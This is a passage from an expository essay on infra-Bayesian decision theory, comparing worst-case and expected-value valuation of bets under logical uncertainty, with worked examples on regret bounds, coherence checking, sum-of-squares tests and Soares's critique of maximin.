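A reasoner doesn't necessarily need sets of distributions to learn such patterns. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) proves a related result for a single distribution, which averages over a vast class of hypotheses and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. The result covers patterns that set lower and upper limits on the probability of the next bit. If the true distribution respects the limits, the squared amounts by which the predictions fall outside them have an expected sum of at most (K + C) × ln 2 / 2. K is the length in bits of the shortest program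 that computes the limits, and C is a constant. If K + C is 100, for example, the expected number of predictions that miss the limits by more than 0.1 is at most about 3,466 over the infinite sequence.

Solomonoff induction, a standard model of ideal prediction, can fail to learn even the pattern of repeated bits. Kusum's predictor avoids this failure by using a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. So the predictor shows only that a reasoner with more computing power than any real machine can learn partial patterns without sets of probabilities. The predictor also assigns an exact probability to each bit that the pattern leaves open, so it gives no guaranteed minimum for a bet on that bit.

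### The argument from guarantees

Kosoy judges a hypothesis by its worst member because doing so gives the reasoner a guarantee. If the reasoner can learn the hypotheses on its list, and one of them is true, then in the long run it earns at least what that hypothesis guarantees. Several hypotheses may be true at once, since each describes only part of the world. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that the reasoner's average reward is then at least roughly the largest of their guarantees.

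Suppose that in each round the reasoner can take a guaranteed 0.4, a ticket on the next odd bit or a ticket on the next even bit. The coin-flip hypothesis guarantees an average of 0.5 from the even tickets. If, in addition, each odd bit is 1 with probability at least 0.8, and this hypothesis is on the list, the reasoner will learn to take the odd tickets and earn at least 0.8 on average. A reasoner that valued each hypothesis by its best member would have no such guarantee. Under the coin-flip hypothesis, it would value the odd ticket at 1 and might keep taking it even if every odd bit were 0.

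Supporters of the theory say it assumes the worst only about what the reasoner cannot learn. They compare this to reasoning from axioms, where a reasoner that prepares for the worst model of the axioms secures every gain it could prove from them.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, doubted that worst-case reasoning is necessary. He suggested that best-case reasoning might give the same results if the rest of the theory changed to match, and that the important step might be to avoid taking an expected value over the part a hypothesis leaves open. He didn't think risk aversion was a good enough reason to use the worst case, because risk-averse people don't usually assume the worst. Kosoy replied with the argument from guarantees, which has no counterpart for best-case reasoning, and Shah accepted that point.

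Shah still worried that the theory might not distinguish caution from ignorance. Suppose another agent chooses the odd bits, and you suspect it slightly favours 1. A cautious person might make a small bet on 1, but a reasoner that assumes nothing about the odd bits never would. It could make the bet if it gave some probability to a hypothesis on which 1 is more likely, as in the example with the value of 0.32, though it would then have to justify that probability.

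Kosoy has also said that minimax regret reduces to maximin if hypotheses can depend on the payoffs, and that an unpublished theorem shows that almost any guarantee can be expressed in infra-Bayesian form. If so, the worst-case rule is less restrictive than it looks. The argument still applies only to someone who wants a guarantee, and there are other ways to get one. For example, the agent of Oesterheld and colleagues would also eventually earn an average of at least 0.5 per round, without using credal sets.

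### How quickly a reasoner can learn

Regret measures how much the reasoner loses while it is learning, which a long-run guarantee leaves unspecified. Let V be the highest lower expectation that any option has under the true hypothesis. The regret after T rounds is T × V minus the reasoner's expected total reward. In each round an adversary may choose any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for the selected option. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average loss per round shrinks to zero.

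Kosoy introduced this setting in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), and Appel and Kosoy generalised it in 2025. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient method for a special case. All of these bounds require that the reasoner knows how outcomes determine rewards, sees the outcome of every round, and has a true hypothesis on its list. The bounds hold for each hypothesis on the list, so they don't depend on the reasoner's prior. The table leaves out logarithmic factors and some constants.

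| Source | Setting | Growth of regret | Efficient method? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appel and Kosoy | Finitely many options and outcomes; hypotheses are linear constraints with Z parameters | Z√T | Not addressed |
| Appel and Kosoy | T episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions; limited total reward per episode | H√(S³AT) | No |
| Kosoy and Pathak | Options and outcomes each fill a ball; hypotheses are linear constraints on the average outcome | √T | Yes |

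The first result improves on the 2024 bound, which grew with Z² instead of Z. The second improves on an earlier bound, which grew with T^(2/3) instead of √T. After a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000.

Appel and Kosoy's method gets its estimates from a prediction market with one bettor for each hypothesis. The market also needs a pessimistic bettor, which profits if the estimates are too high. Suppose a true hypothesis says only that an option pays at least 0.7 on average, and the option always pays 0.8. Without the pessimistic bettor, the market could predict 0.9 forever without contradicting the hypothesis. The pessimistic bettor makes money from that mistake until the estimate falls. The ban on overestimation plays a similar role in the theory of Oesterheld and colleagues.

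Kosoy and Pathak's learner uses an ellipsoid to record which average outcomes seem possible for each option. It scores each option by combining the worst reward with a penalty for outcomes far from this record, and repeatedly plays the option with the best score. When the observed average has strayed far enough, it enlarges the ellipsoid and chooses again. It needs only about log T enlargements, and no method can make regret grow more slowly than √T in this setting.

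Small changes to the setting make the problem NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can quickly check. One such change is replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the set of all probability distributions over a finite list of possibilities. This is discouraging for bets on sentences, because k sentences have finitely many combinations of truth values, so a bet on them leads naturally to a simplex.

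### Beliefs about computations

None of these regret bounds covers logical uncertainty. They concern outcomes that the reasoner observes in every round, but the truth of a mathematical sentence may remain unknown until someone finds a proof. Kosoy's 2017 theorem does not cover logical uncertainty either, because it applies to sequences of observations rather than formal logic and does not account for computation time.

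Kusum's predictor has no lasting uncertainty about the digits of π. A short program prints them, so one of the predictor's hypotheses gives every digit correctly. After seeing enough digits, the predictor would forecast the rest almost perfectly, although a limited reasoner could not.

Remote digits of π also cause a problem for the argument from guarantees. A limited reasoner would like to treat them as random, but that hypothesis is false, because the digits are fixed and the only true distribution gives each digit its actual value with probability 1. The guarantee applies only if a hypothesis on the list is true, so it doesn't protect a reasoner whose best hypothesis is that the digits are random. The theorems on pseudorandom sequences in logical induction and in the theory of Oesterheld and colleagues deal with this case.

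A hypothesis about many digits at once can still be true. One example is that at least 450 digits in each of the first few blocks of 1,000 are odd. The first block has 516 odd digits, so it fits. Under this hypothesis, a package of $1 tickets on all the digits in a block has a lower expectation of $450. But a ticket on any one digit is still worth zero, because the hypothesis is compatible with that digit being even.

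Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy proposed in 2021, deals with computations more directly. Each possibility in its hypotheses assigns an output to every program in some collection and specifies a physical state. The reasoner can leave a program's output open, as it did with the odd bits, or connect it to something physical, such as what appears on a computer's screen. Some of these assignments are mathematically impossible, as some plausible worlds are. The theory therefore lets a reasoner express uncertainty about a computation, but the regret bounds of 2025 and 2026 do not extend to this theory.

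Kosoy has also sketched a logic in which each sentence stands for a credal set. "A and B" stands for the set of distributions in both sets, and "A or B" for the smallest convex set containing both. If A is "the coin always lands heads" and B is "the coin always lands tails", then "A or B" allows every probability of heads from 0 to 1. The basic version has no "not", so it cannot directly express a bet against a sentence.

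Kosoy and Appel see the market in their 2025 method as evidence that infra-Bayesianism and logical induction belong together. They think a fuller treatment of logical uncertainty would also require metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking.

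## Which valuation a limited reasoner can compute

If the worlds must be consistent with all the axioms, no program can calculate the worst-case value or the expected value of every bet. Consider a ticket that pays $1 if a certain computer program eventually stops. If the program stops, a record of its run serves as a proof from the axioms of arithmetic that it does, so the ticket pays $1 in every world consistent with the axioms, and its worst-case value is $1. If the program never stops, and the axioms prove only truths, the ticket pays nothing in at least one of these worlds, so its worst-case value is 0. A program that could compute the worst-case value of every such ticket would therefore solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. Expected values can't be computed for every bet either, because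 no computable probability distribution is consistent with all the consequences of the axioms.

The calculation is at least possible with plausible worlds, because D is finite. The reasoner can list the atoms in D and in the bet, try every combination of truth values, and discard those that conflict with D. But each extra atom doubles the number of combinations, and 100 atoms have about 10³⁰.

### Finding the worst plausible world

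Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some combination of truth values makes a formula true. It is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard and a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Suppose D is empty and a ticket pays $1 if a formula F is false. The ticket's worst-case value is $0 if some combination makes F true, and $1 if none does. So a fast method for finding worst-case values would also solve satisfiability quickly, and P would equal NP.

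To value many bets by their worst case, a trader has to find the world in which the most of them lose. Doty (2026), in *Arbitrage Opportunities Correspond to Probability Inequality Identities*, proves that this is a MaxSAT problem, which means finding the largest number of sentences on a list that can be true together. In one example, where a share pays $1 if its sentence is true, a trader buys a share of A for 40 cents and a share of B for 50 cents, and sells a share of "A and B" for 30 cents and a share of "A or B" for 70 cents. Each purchase loses if its sentence is false, and each sale loses if its sentence is true. The number of losing bets is therefore the number of true sentences among not-A, not-B, "A and B" and "A or B", which is two in every world. The trader would gain $2.10 if no bet lost, and each losing bet reduces this by $1, so the trader is certain to gain 10 cents.

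The profit exists because the prices break a law of probability, P(A) + P(B) = P("A and B") + P("A or B"). The two prices on the left add up to 90 cents and the two on the right to $1. Doty's central theorem, which a computer has checked line by line, generalises this. A set of trades guarantees a profit exactly when a corresponding inequality holds for every probability function. In the example, the inequality is

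P("A and B") + P("A or B") + 0.90 < P(A) + P(B) + 1.00.

Proving such an inequality is equivalent to bounding the answer to the MaxSAT problem. So a reasoner verifying a guaranteed profit faces the same problem whether it works with worlds or with probabilities. The theorem covers any classical logic, so the equivalence holds even where no program can decide what is provable or settle every case.

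Whoever takes the other side of the four trades loses 10 cents in every world. Doty detects such mistakes by looking at the best case instead of the worst. A set of trades is incoherent if its highest payoff is below zero, and finding that payoff is a MaxSAT problem about how many trades can succeed together. A trader could run a MaxSAT program to catch errors in a strategy before using it. Detecting incoherence is coNP-hard, meaning at least as hard as showing that a formula has no solution, and Doty concludes that nobody should expect to check coherence reliably by hand.

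### Keeping probabilities coherent

An expected-value reasoner needs probabilities that are consistent with each other. Finger (2019), in *Quantitative Logic Reasoning*, describes the problem of checking this, called probabilistic satisfiability. Given a list of sentences with a probability for each, the problem is to decide whether any distribution over the worlds produces all of them. By de Finetti's theorem, the prices are coherent exactly when such a distribution exists. This problem is also NP-complete, and ordinary satisfiability is the special case in which every probability is 1.

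In one of Finger's examples, a doctor believes that every patient with a certain disease has at least two of three genes, but that each gene occurs in only 60% of patients. These beliefs conflict because the first implies that patients have at least 2 of the genes on average, and the second implies that they have 1.8. If the doctor trades at these probabilities, a bookie can buy a $1 ticket on each gene from the doctor for 60 cents. For each pair of genes, the bookie can also sell the doctor a $1 ticket that pays $1 if the patient has at least one of the pair. The bookie collects a net $1.20 at the start and ends up with at least 20 cents however many genes the patient has.

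If the prices of k sentences are coherent, some distribution over at most k + 1 worlds produces them. For 20 sentences built from 100 atoms, that means at most 21 worlds out of about 10³⁰. Checking such a distribution is quick, but finding the right worlds is hard. Finger describes a method that starts with a few worlds and adds others one at a time. At each step it has a candidate Dutch book, and a satisfiability program searches for a world in which those bets might not win. If none exists, the prices are incoherent. The method therefore checks probabilities by repeatedly solving problems much like the search for a worst world.

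Finger notes that probabilistic satisfiability can be hard even for sentences whose ordinary satisfiability is easy to decide. This favors worst-case valuation less than it seems to, because finding a worst case can also be hard. If every sentence has the form "A or B", with or without negations, a computer can quickly decide whether all of them can be true together. But a trader with a bet on each sentence may need to know the largest number that can be true together to find its worst case, and computing that number is NP-hard.

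Coherence also doesn't determine which distribution to use, and calculating with a particular one can be harder still. If a reasoner gives every combination of truth values the same probability, the price of a formula is the fraction of combinations that make it true, so the reasoner has to count them. This counting problem is #P-hard. It is at least as hard as satisfiability, because a formula is satisfiable exactly when its count is above zero.

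*Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (Chen, Fortnow and colleagues, 2008) finds this difficulty in automated markets, where a program quotes a price for every bet and adjusts it after each trade. Computing prices with Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule, a popular pricing formula, is #P-hard even if traders can make only a few simple kinds of bet, and even where a computer could quickly match buyers with sellers directly.

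*Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (2025) proves that prices are also #P-hard to compute under a different formula, based on logarithmic utility. The proof needs only bets of the form "A or B" in which at most one of the two events is negated. The worst case for someone who has sold such bets is that every event happens, because then every bet pays. A seller, unlike a buyer, can therefore compute the worst-case value trivially, even though the market price is hard to compute.

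Credal sets do not make consistency harder to check. *A Logic for Reasoning about Upper Probabilities* (2014) considers statements about the highest probability that each event has in a set of distributions. Deciding whether such statements can all be true together is again NP-complete.

### How slow logical induction is

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that their algorithm finishes each day's calculation, but they do not say how long it takes. The time depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and fractions, which they leave open. To find prices, the algorithm in their proof tries every possible list of prices until one keeps the pool's gain within the limit in every world. If the pool traded 100 sentences and prices were whole numbers of cents, there would be more than 10²⁰⁰ possible lists, and the algorithm would have to check each one it tried against about 10³⁰ combinations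 of truth values. To apply the budgets, it must also search the plausible worlds for each trader. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the algorithm as interesting in theory but impractical.

A faster algorithm could not remove all of the uncertainty about timing. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any margin, a day after which the price must stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence is provable. Someone could then search simultaneously for a proof of φ and for a price of φ that is outside a margin after the day calculated for that margin. If φ is provable, the first search succeeds. If it is not, its price settles below $1, so the second search succeeds. The two searches would together decide provability, which no program can do, so Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that no logical inductor has a computable rate of convergence. A similar limit applies to worst-case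 values, because no program can calculate how long to wait for a proof of φ to enter D.

### Bets that Alice can check

Benavoli and colleagues respond to these difficulties by requiring less of their gambler, Alice. The standard theory requires her to accept every bet that cannot lose money, even when she has no practical way to recognise one. Theirs requires her to accept such a bet only when she can efficiently verify that it is safe. They consider bets whose payoffs are polynomials in one or more unknown numbers. Deciding whether a polynomial is ever negative is NP-hard in general, but a sum of squares of polynomials is never negative, and a computer can efficiently decide whether a polynomial has that form.

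| | Standard theory | Benavoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Alice must accept | Every bet that never pays less than zero | Every bet that is a sum of squares |
| Alice must refuse | Every bet that is certain to lose | Every bet that is certain to lose and whose opposite is a sum of squares |

Both theories share the remaining axioms, which are the earlier rules for sums and positive multiples of accepted bets and one additional rule. If Alice would accept a bet with any extra payment added, however small, she must also accept it without the payment.

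One of their examples is the bet 4x⁴ + 4x³y − 3x²y² + 5y⁴, where x and y can be any numbers. Because of the negative term, it isn't obvious whether this bet can lose. But it equals

(2x² + xy − 2y²)² + (2xy + y²)².

The first square expands to 4x⁴ + 4x³y − 7x²y² − 4xy³ + 4y⁴ and the second to 4x²y² + 4xy³ + y⁴. They add up to the original bet, so Alice must accept it. To find the squares, a computer arranges the coefficients in a matrix whose rows and columns stand for x², xy and y². Several matrices describe the same bet, since x² times y² equals xy times xy. The bet is a sum of squares exactly when one of these matrices is positive semidefinite, and a computer can search for such a matrix efficiently. For a bet of degree 4 in 100 variables, the matrix has 5,151 rows, which is large but far smaller than 2¹⁰⁰.

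Some safe bets fail the test, such as x²y²(x² + y² − 1) + 1, an example from Benavoli and colleagues that always pays at least 26/27 of a dollar, or about 96 cents. It expands to x⁴y² + x²y⁴ − x²y² + 1. If this were a sum of squares, the polynomials being squared could contain only the terms x²y, xy², xy and 1, because any others would leave terms such as x⁶ or x² that cannot cancel. The x²y² term could then come only from squaring multiples of xy, so its coefficient could not be −1.

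Adding a fixed payment to this bet doesn't change that coefficient, so no payment makes the bet a sum of squares. Alice can therefore refuse a bet that always pays at least 96 cents without violating the theory, even if someone offers her a million dollars to take it. She can also accept the opposite bet, which always loses at least 96 cents.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2019), in *Bernstein's socks and polynomial-time provable coherence*, extend the approach to other tests. A test must run in polynomial time, pass only safe bets, and pass all sums and positive multiples of the bets it passes. Alice has polynomial-time coherence if the bets she accepts never commit her to a loss that the test can recognise. They treat this as a logic in which bets are the formulas and a certain loss of 1 is the contradiction. If every bet passes the test once a large enough payment is added to it, accepting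 the certain loss commits Alice to accepting every bet, just as a contradiction implies every sentence. The polynomial in the last example shows that sums of squares don't meet this condition when x and y can be any numbers.

The computed value of a bet can depend on the test used. For a number x between 0 and 1, another test passes bets that are sums of x², x(1 − x) and (1 − x)² with no negative coefficients. The bet (x − ½)² is a square, so the first test gives it its correct worst-case value of 0. But it equals ¼x² − ½x(1 − x) + ¼(1 − x)², which fails the second test because the middle coefficient is negative. The bet passes only with an added payment of at least 0.25, so the second test values it at −0.25. Allowing similar terms up to degree 10 raises this value to about −0.03.

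*Computational Complexity and the Nature of Quantum Mechanics* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2019) derives quantum theory from coherence and polynomial-time inference. It traces entanglement to bets that always lose, although nobody can verify this in polynomial time. The paper on Bernstein's socks uses the same idea to produce a form of entanglement between two classical coins.

### Values that are too low but safe

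An unfinished calculation affects the two valuations differently. If a reasoner has not had time to discard every world that conflicts with D, it takes the minimum over too many worlds. Extra worlds can lower a minimum but never raise it, so the worst-case value may be too low, but a reasoner who pays no more than this value still cannot lose money. The expected value may be too high or too low, because the bet may pay more or less in the extra worlds than in the others.

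The table shows this for the bet −5 + 10φ + 10ψ. The reasoner has overlooked one consequence of D and assigns equal probability to each combination of truth values it has not ruled out.

| Overlooked consequence | Worst-case value: calculated | Correct | Expected value: calculated | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "φ or ψ" | −$5 | $5 | $5 | $8.33 |
| "φ and ψ are not both true" | −$5 | −$5 | $5 | $1.67 |

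In the second case, the expected-value reasoner would pay up to $5 for a bet it would value at $1.67 if it had finished the calculation.

Benavoli and colleagues prove that in their theory, too, the most Alice must be willing to pay for a bet never exceeds its true lower expectation, because every bet that passes the sum-of-squares test is safe. The theorem assumes that the bets she has already accepted do not add up to a sure loss, and she may have no efficient way to check this.

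The theory also allows conditions on the unknown numbers, so it can cover bets on sentences. Each sentence becomes a variable x with the condition x² = x, which only 0 and 1 satisfy. Suppose a reasoner receives $1, sells a share of each of three unresolved sentences, and gets a free share of "both are true" for each of the three pairs. If s of the sentences are true, the bet pays (s − 1)(s − 2)/2, which is $0 when s is 1 or 2, and $1 when s is 0 or 3. The simplest version of the test, which uses only squares of first-degree expressions, can rewrite the bet as ½(s − 1.5)² − 0.125 and so gives a value of −12.5 cents. This is too low because the calculation doesn't use the fact that s must be a whole number. The next version allows squares of second-degree expressions and gives the correct value of 0, because a bet that always pays 0 or 1 equals its own square.

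The error is one-sided when the reasoner saves time by discarding too few worlds. If it instead examines only some of the plausible worlds, it may miss the worst one and value the bet too highly. Sampling works much better for expected values. If a bet pays between $0 and $1, its average payoff over 10,000 worlds, drawn at random according to the reasoner's probabilities, is usually within a cent of the expected value, however many worlds there are. But drawing the sample can be hard if D is complicated, since even finding one plausible world is a satisfiability problem.

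An expected-value reasoner can also choose to err on the low side. If Alice's accepted bets are compatible with only one probability distribution, the theorem gives her a price no higher than the bet's expected value. She could still lose money on a particular bet at that price, though a worst-case reasoner could not.

A safe value may be too low to be useful. The quickest way to compute a safe value is to rule out no combination of outcomes and assume the worst for every share, much as the modified budget for logical induction does. In Doty's example, this would value the four trades at −$1.90 instead of 10 cents, and the reasoner would turn down a guaranteed profit. A more careful test can also give a useless answer. Benavoli and colleagues suppose that Alice will buy or sell an unknown number x at a price of 1, and x² also at a price of 1. These prices imply that x has zero variance, so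 x must be 1 and a contract that pays x⁴ is worth 1. But a test limited to polynomials of degree 4 sets no upper limit on the price at which she might refuse to sell the contract.

The test does better when the unknown numbers have a limited range. Benavoli and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, Alice's buying price then rises towards the true lower expectation as the test allows polynomials of higher degree. The price sometimes equals that expectation even at a low degree. In a case study, they used the prices of 22 options on the S&P 500 stock index to set limits on the probability that the index would end above various levels, and their limits matched those of the standard theory.

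The safety argument also requires everything in D to be true. Suppose a reasoner accepts a proof of "φ or ψ" and pays $4 for −5 + 10φ + 10ψ, which it now values at $5. If the proof is wrong and both sentences are false, it loses $9. If a proof depends on 200 lemmas, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 18%.

Machine checking makes such errors much rarer, and anyone can check a sum of squares by multiplying it out. An expected-value reasoner can allow for the remaining risk by giving the theorem a probability slightly below 1. A worst-case reasoner must either keep the theorem and value the bet at $5, or remove it from D and value the bet at −$5.

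## Informed opponents and the cost of caution

The worst-case rule protects a buyer from a seller who has computed the digits, but it makes her turn down many bets that would have been profitable. How much profit she gives up depends on what the seller knows. An expected-value buyer can instead account for the seller's knowledge, even if she is unsure how much he knows.

### A seller who knows some of the digits

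Suppose a seller knows half of 1,000 remote binary digits of π. For each digit, he can offer a ticket that pays if the digit is 1. He offers it whenever he doesn't know the digit or knows that it is 0. He therefore withholds about 250 tickets and offers the other 750. About 250 of those 750 win, so an offered ticket wins with probability 1/3.

In general, the seller makes an offer with probability (1 − q) + q/2. The probability that he makes an offer and the digit is 1 is (1 − q)/2. Dividing the second by the first gives

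P(the digit is 1, given an offer) = (1 − q)/(2 − q).

| Share of digits the seller knows | Chance that an offered ticket wins | Expected profit at 40 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | +10 cents |
| 1/10 | 0.47 | +7 cents |
| 1/3 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/3 | −7 cents |
| 9/10 | 0.09 | −31 cents |
| 1 | 0 | −40 cents |

The ticket's expected value falls to its worst-case value of zero when the seller knows every digit. An expected-value buyer stops paying 40 cents once the seller knows a third of the digits. A worst-case buyer refuses in every row, which costs her an expected 7 cents per offer if the seller knows only a tenth of them.

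The buyer will rarely know q, but for a single offer she needs only its average, because both probabilities in the calculation are linear in q. If she thinks the seller is equally likely to know every digit or none, the average is 1/2 and the ticket is worth 1/3. If she assumes only that q is at most 1/2, the ticket's lower expectation is also 1/3. If she places no limit on q, the lower expectation is zero.

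The formula assumes that a seller who doesn't know the digit would still sell for 40 cents. But if he thinks the ticket is worth 50 cents, he would expect to lose money by selling it for 40, so the price suggests that he knows something. Readers raised similar points in the comments on Nate Soares's *Knightian uncertainty*. One imagined someone who tosses a coin, looks at it and then offers a bet, and argued that a Bayesian should either accept the bet or change her beliefs until it is no longer attractive. Another pointed out that the offer is evidence about this toss but only weak evidence about whether the coin is fair. A third pointed out that a bluffer could offer a losing bet just to change someone's mind, expecting her to refuse it.

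A buyer does not need a model of the seller if enough bets are settled. If the agent described by Oesterheld and colleagues repeatedly chooses between one of the seller's tickets and keeping its 40 cents, it must average at least 40 cents in the long run, because it can always keep the money. But a seller could deal honestly for the first thousand offers and then sell only losing tickets, and the agent might lose money for some time.

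### An offer that depends on a prediction

An opponent can also profit by knowing how the reasoner will choose. Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with the Simplified Adversarial Offer, a choice between a certain 0.5 and a risky option. The risky option pays 1 if the agent's program takes the certain 0.5 when run on this same problem, and 0 otherwise, so it pays only if a perfect predictor expects the agent to refuse it.

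Logical omniscience leads to a contradiction here, because a deterministic agent that knows its own choice cannot choose the option it values most. If it knows that it will take the 0.5, it also knows that the risky option is worth 1, so it should take that instead. If it knows that it will take the risky option, that option is worth 0, so it should take the 0.5.

A worst-case reasoner takes the certain 0.5 from the first round, because the risky option might pay nothing. Oesterheld and colleagues' agent learns to do the same. It must earn an average of at least 0.5 per round in the limit, because the certain option guarantees that much. The risky option pays nothing whenever the agent takes it, so the agent must take the certain option in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

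A learner that tries to minimise regret can do much worse. Suppose it takes the certain option in a share f of the rounds, so that it earns f/2 per round. Always taking the certain option would have earned 0.5. Always taking the risky one appears to have earned f, because the risky option was worth 1 in each round where the learner refused it. The learner's regret per round is the larger of 0.5 and f, minus f/2. This is smallest at f = 0.5, where the learner's regret and earnings are both 0.25. Always taking the certain option would double both.

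The learner could achieve low regret by choosing at random if the predictor could not foresee the result. Oesterheld and colleagues don't think rationality should require this, mainly because minimising regret can mean minimising what the agent earns.

They also prove that when two of their agents play a game against each other, each earns in the long run at least its maximin payoff, the most it can guarantee with one fixed action. The agents may earn much more than this. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each earns 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a player who defects alone earns 1 and leaves the other with 0. A player who assumes the worst will defect, which guarantees 0.2. Yet some pairs of these agents learn to cooperate almost all the time and earn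 close to 0.6 each. The cooperation result shows only that such pairs exist, and other pairs may earn barely more than 0.2.

### A thousand tickets at 40 cents

Refusing to bet can be expensive if nobody has selected the digits to the buyer's disadvantage. Suppose a reasoner can pay $400 for 1,000 tickets, each of which pays $1 if a different remote binary digit of π is 1. As long as D contains nothing about these digits, all of them are 0 in some plausible world, so the worst case is a loss of $400. But if each digit is 1 with probability one half, the expected profit is $100.

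If the reasoner also treats the digits as independent, the standard deviation of the profit is √(1,000 × ½ × ½), or about $16. The package loses money only if fewer than 400 of the digits are 1, which is more than six standard deviations below the expected 500 and has a probability of about 1 in 10 billion.

If a credal set gives each digit a probability of at least 0.45 of being 1, the package's lower expectation is $450 − $400 = $50. Expected values add up however the digits are related, so the calculation doesn't assume independence, but it also doesn't limit the risk of a loss. Under one distribution in the set, the digits are all 1 with probability 0.45 and all 0 otherwise. The expected profit is then $50, but the reasoner loses the whole $400 with probability 0.55.

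A judgement about the whole block, like the earlier one about odd digits, does limit that risk. If at least 450 of the 1,000 digits are 1, the package makes at least $50.

| What the reasoner assumes | Value of one ticket after paying 40 cents | Value of 1,000 tickets after paying $400 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (worst case) | −$0.40 | −$400 |
| At least 450 of the digits are 1 | −$0.40 | +$50 |
| Each digit is 1 with probability at least 0.45 | +$0.05 | +$50 |
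| Each digit is 1 with probability 0.5 | +$0.10 | +$100 |

An expected-value reasoner also needs the independence assumption to be confident of a profit. Someone who thought every number of 1s from 0 to 1,000 equally likely would still expect to make $100, but would have a 40% chance of losing money. That much doubt would make sense for a coin of unknown bias. It is harder to justify for π, because about half of its many known binary digits are 1.

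Buying many tickets does not protect the buyer against an informed seller. If the seller knows half the digits and chooses which tickets to offer, each ticket wins with probability 1/3, and the buyer should expect to lose about $67 on the package. She can avoid this loss by choosing the digits herself after he commits to the price.

### Soares's case against maximin

In *Knightian uncertainty*, Soares criticises the rule of maximising minimum expected utility, which is maximin applied to lower expectations. Utility measures how much someone values an outcome, and it need not rise in proportion to money. He argues that people adopt the rule because they want to be cautious, but that it doesn't make them cautious.

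His main example is the Game of Drawers. You face one of two boxes, without knowing which, and must open drawer A or drawer B. For simplicity, dollars count as utility.

| | Box 1 | Box 2 | Smallest expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer A | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of gaining $99,300 (average $3) | 99% chance of losing $1,000, 1% chance of gaining $99,500 (average $5) | $3 |
| Drawer B | Gain $2 | Gain $10 | $2 |

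A maximin reasoner who assigns no probabilities to the boxes chooses drawer A and, 99 times out of 100, loses $1,000. An expected-value reasoner who thinks the boxes equally likely values drawer A at $4 and drawer B at $6, and so chooses drawer B, which pays a certain $2 or $10 depending on the box. This reasoner would choose drawer A only if they gave Box 1 a probability above 5/6. Soares concludes that the maximin reasoner is too defensive about one kind of uncertainty, while taking risks as readily as any Bayesian when facing the rest.

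A reasoner who values each bet by its smallest payoff avoids the difficulty in this example. Drawer A is then worth −$1,000 and drawer B is worth $2, so the reasoner takes drawer B. The difficulty arises when a reasoner accepts exact probabilities for some events, such as the 1% chance of the large prize, but not for others.

Soares thinks caution belongs in the utilities. Suppose he can either take $100 or roll a thousand-sided die, paying $898 if it lands on 1 and receiving $101 otherwise. The gamble is worth a tenth of a cent more on average, but he would take the $100, because losing $898 would hurt more than the extra dollar would help. If the same numbers were utilities, they would already include that hurt, and he would gamble.

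He can also explain why someone might refuse two bets separately but accept them together, as with Elga's pair. In his example, each bet costs $1,000,000 and pays $2,000,001, one if a coin lands heads and the other if it lands tails. He would refuse either bet alone because he could not afford to lose a million dollars, but he would accept both because together they are certain to make him a dollar. An expected-value reasoner with the same attitude to money would make the same choices about bets on a remote digit of π.

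Another of his examples involves logical uncertainty directly. A tennis match between two badly mismatched players, Anabel and an opponent, is over. A trusted friend gives you a complicated logical sentence that is true exactly when Anabel won, and you haven't worked out whether it is true. You might say that your probability for it should be either 0 or 1, but you don't know which. If your credal set contains both, you will refuse a bet on either player, even at odds of a billion to one in your favour.

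A maximin reasoner accepts the bet in this case if it can toss a fair coin to pick the player, because it then has a probability of one half of winning the bet no matter who won the match. But this works only because the bookie lets it choose a side. If the bookie offers a bet only on Anabel, the reasoner still refuses at any odds.

Soares agrees that caution is right when there is a real adversary. If a bookie scanned people's brains and returned two days later with bets that looked attractive, he says, he would play as defensively as any maximin reasoner. But he would stop once he had evidence that nobody was working against him, whereas a maximin reasoner whose credal set never narrows would keep assuming the worst. Soares's objection, which he puts as "Why ain't you rich?", is that such a reasoner misses chances to make money.

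He concedes that the rule may help people in practice, because they are overconfident and most real bets have payoffs in money or time rather than utility. But he sees no reason why an agent without such biases should treat one part of its uncertainty as though an opponent controlled it.

### The infra-Bayesian reply

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* explains that an infra-Bayesian reasoner, unlike Soares's ideal Bayesian, may be unable to consider the true environment possible. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* argues that if the reasoner knows only that its environment belongs to some set, it might as well prepare for the worst environment in that set.

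Defenders of the theory add that averaging over environments requires a way to weight them. A common approach gives more weight to environments that a short program can describe. A limited reasoner also needs those programs to run quickly, but simulating a universe that contains the reasoner and everything else takes a lot of computation. The defenders prefer the weaker assumption that the universe has some simple properties that are useful to know and take little computation to work out.

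They also deny that the theory makes a reasoner assume the worst forever. One critic objected that he would have a stroke within seconds in the worst case, and that nobody chooses a policy on that basis. The reply was that some hypothesis can place an upper limit on the probability of a stroke. An infra-Bayesian reasoner would learn this hypothesis and plan accordingly.

The Game of Drawers shows how far this answers Soares. Suppose the game is repeated and the reasoner sees which box it faced each time. It may come to accept that Box 2 appears at least a fifth of the time, whichever drawer it opens. Under that hypothesis, the lower expectation is $3.40 for drawer A and $3.60 for drawer B, so the reasoner switches to drawer B. If a hostile host always supplies Box 1, the reasoner keeps choosing drawer A, but so does an expected-value reasoner who has noticed the pattern.

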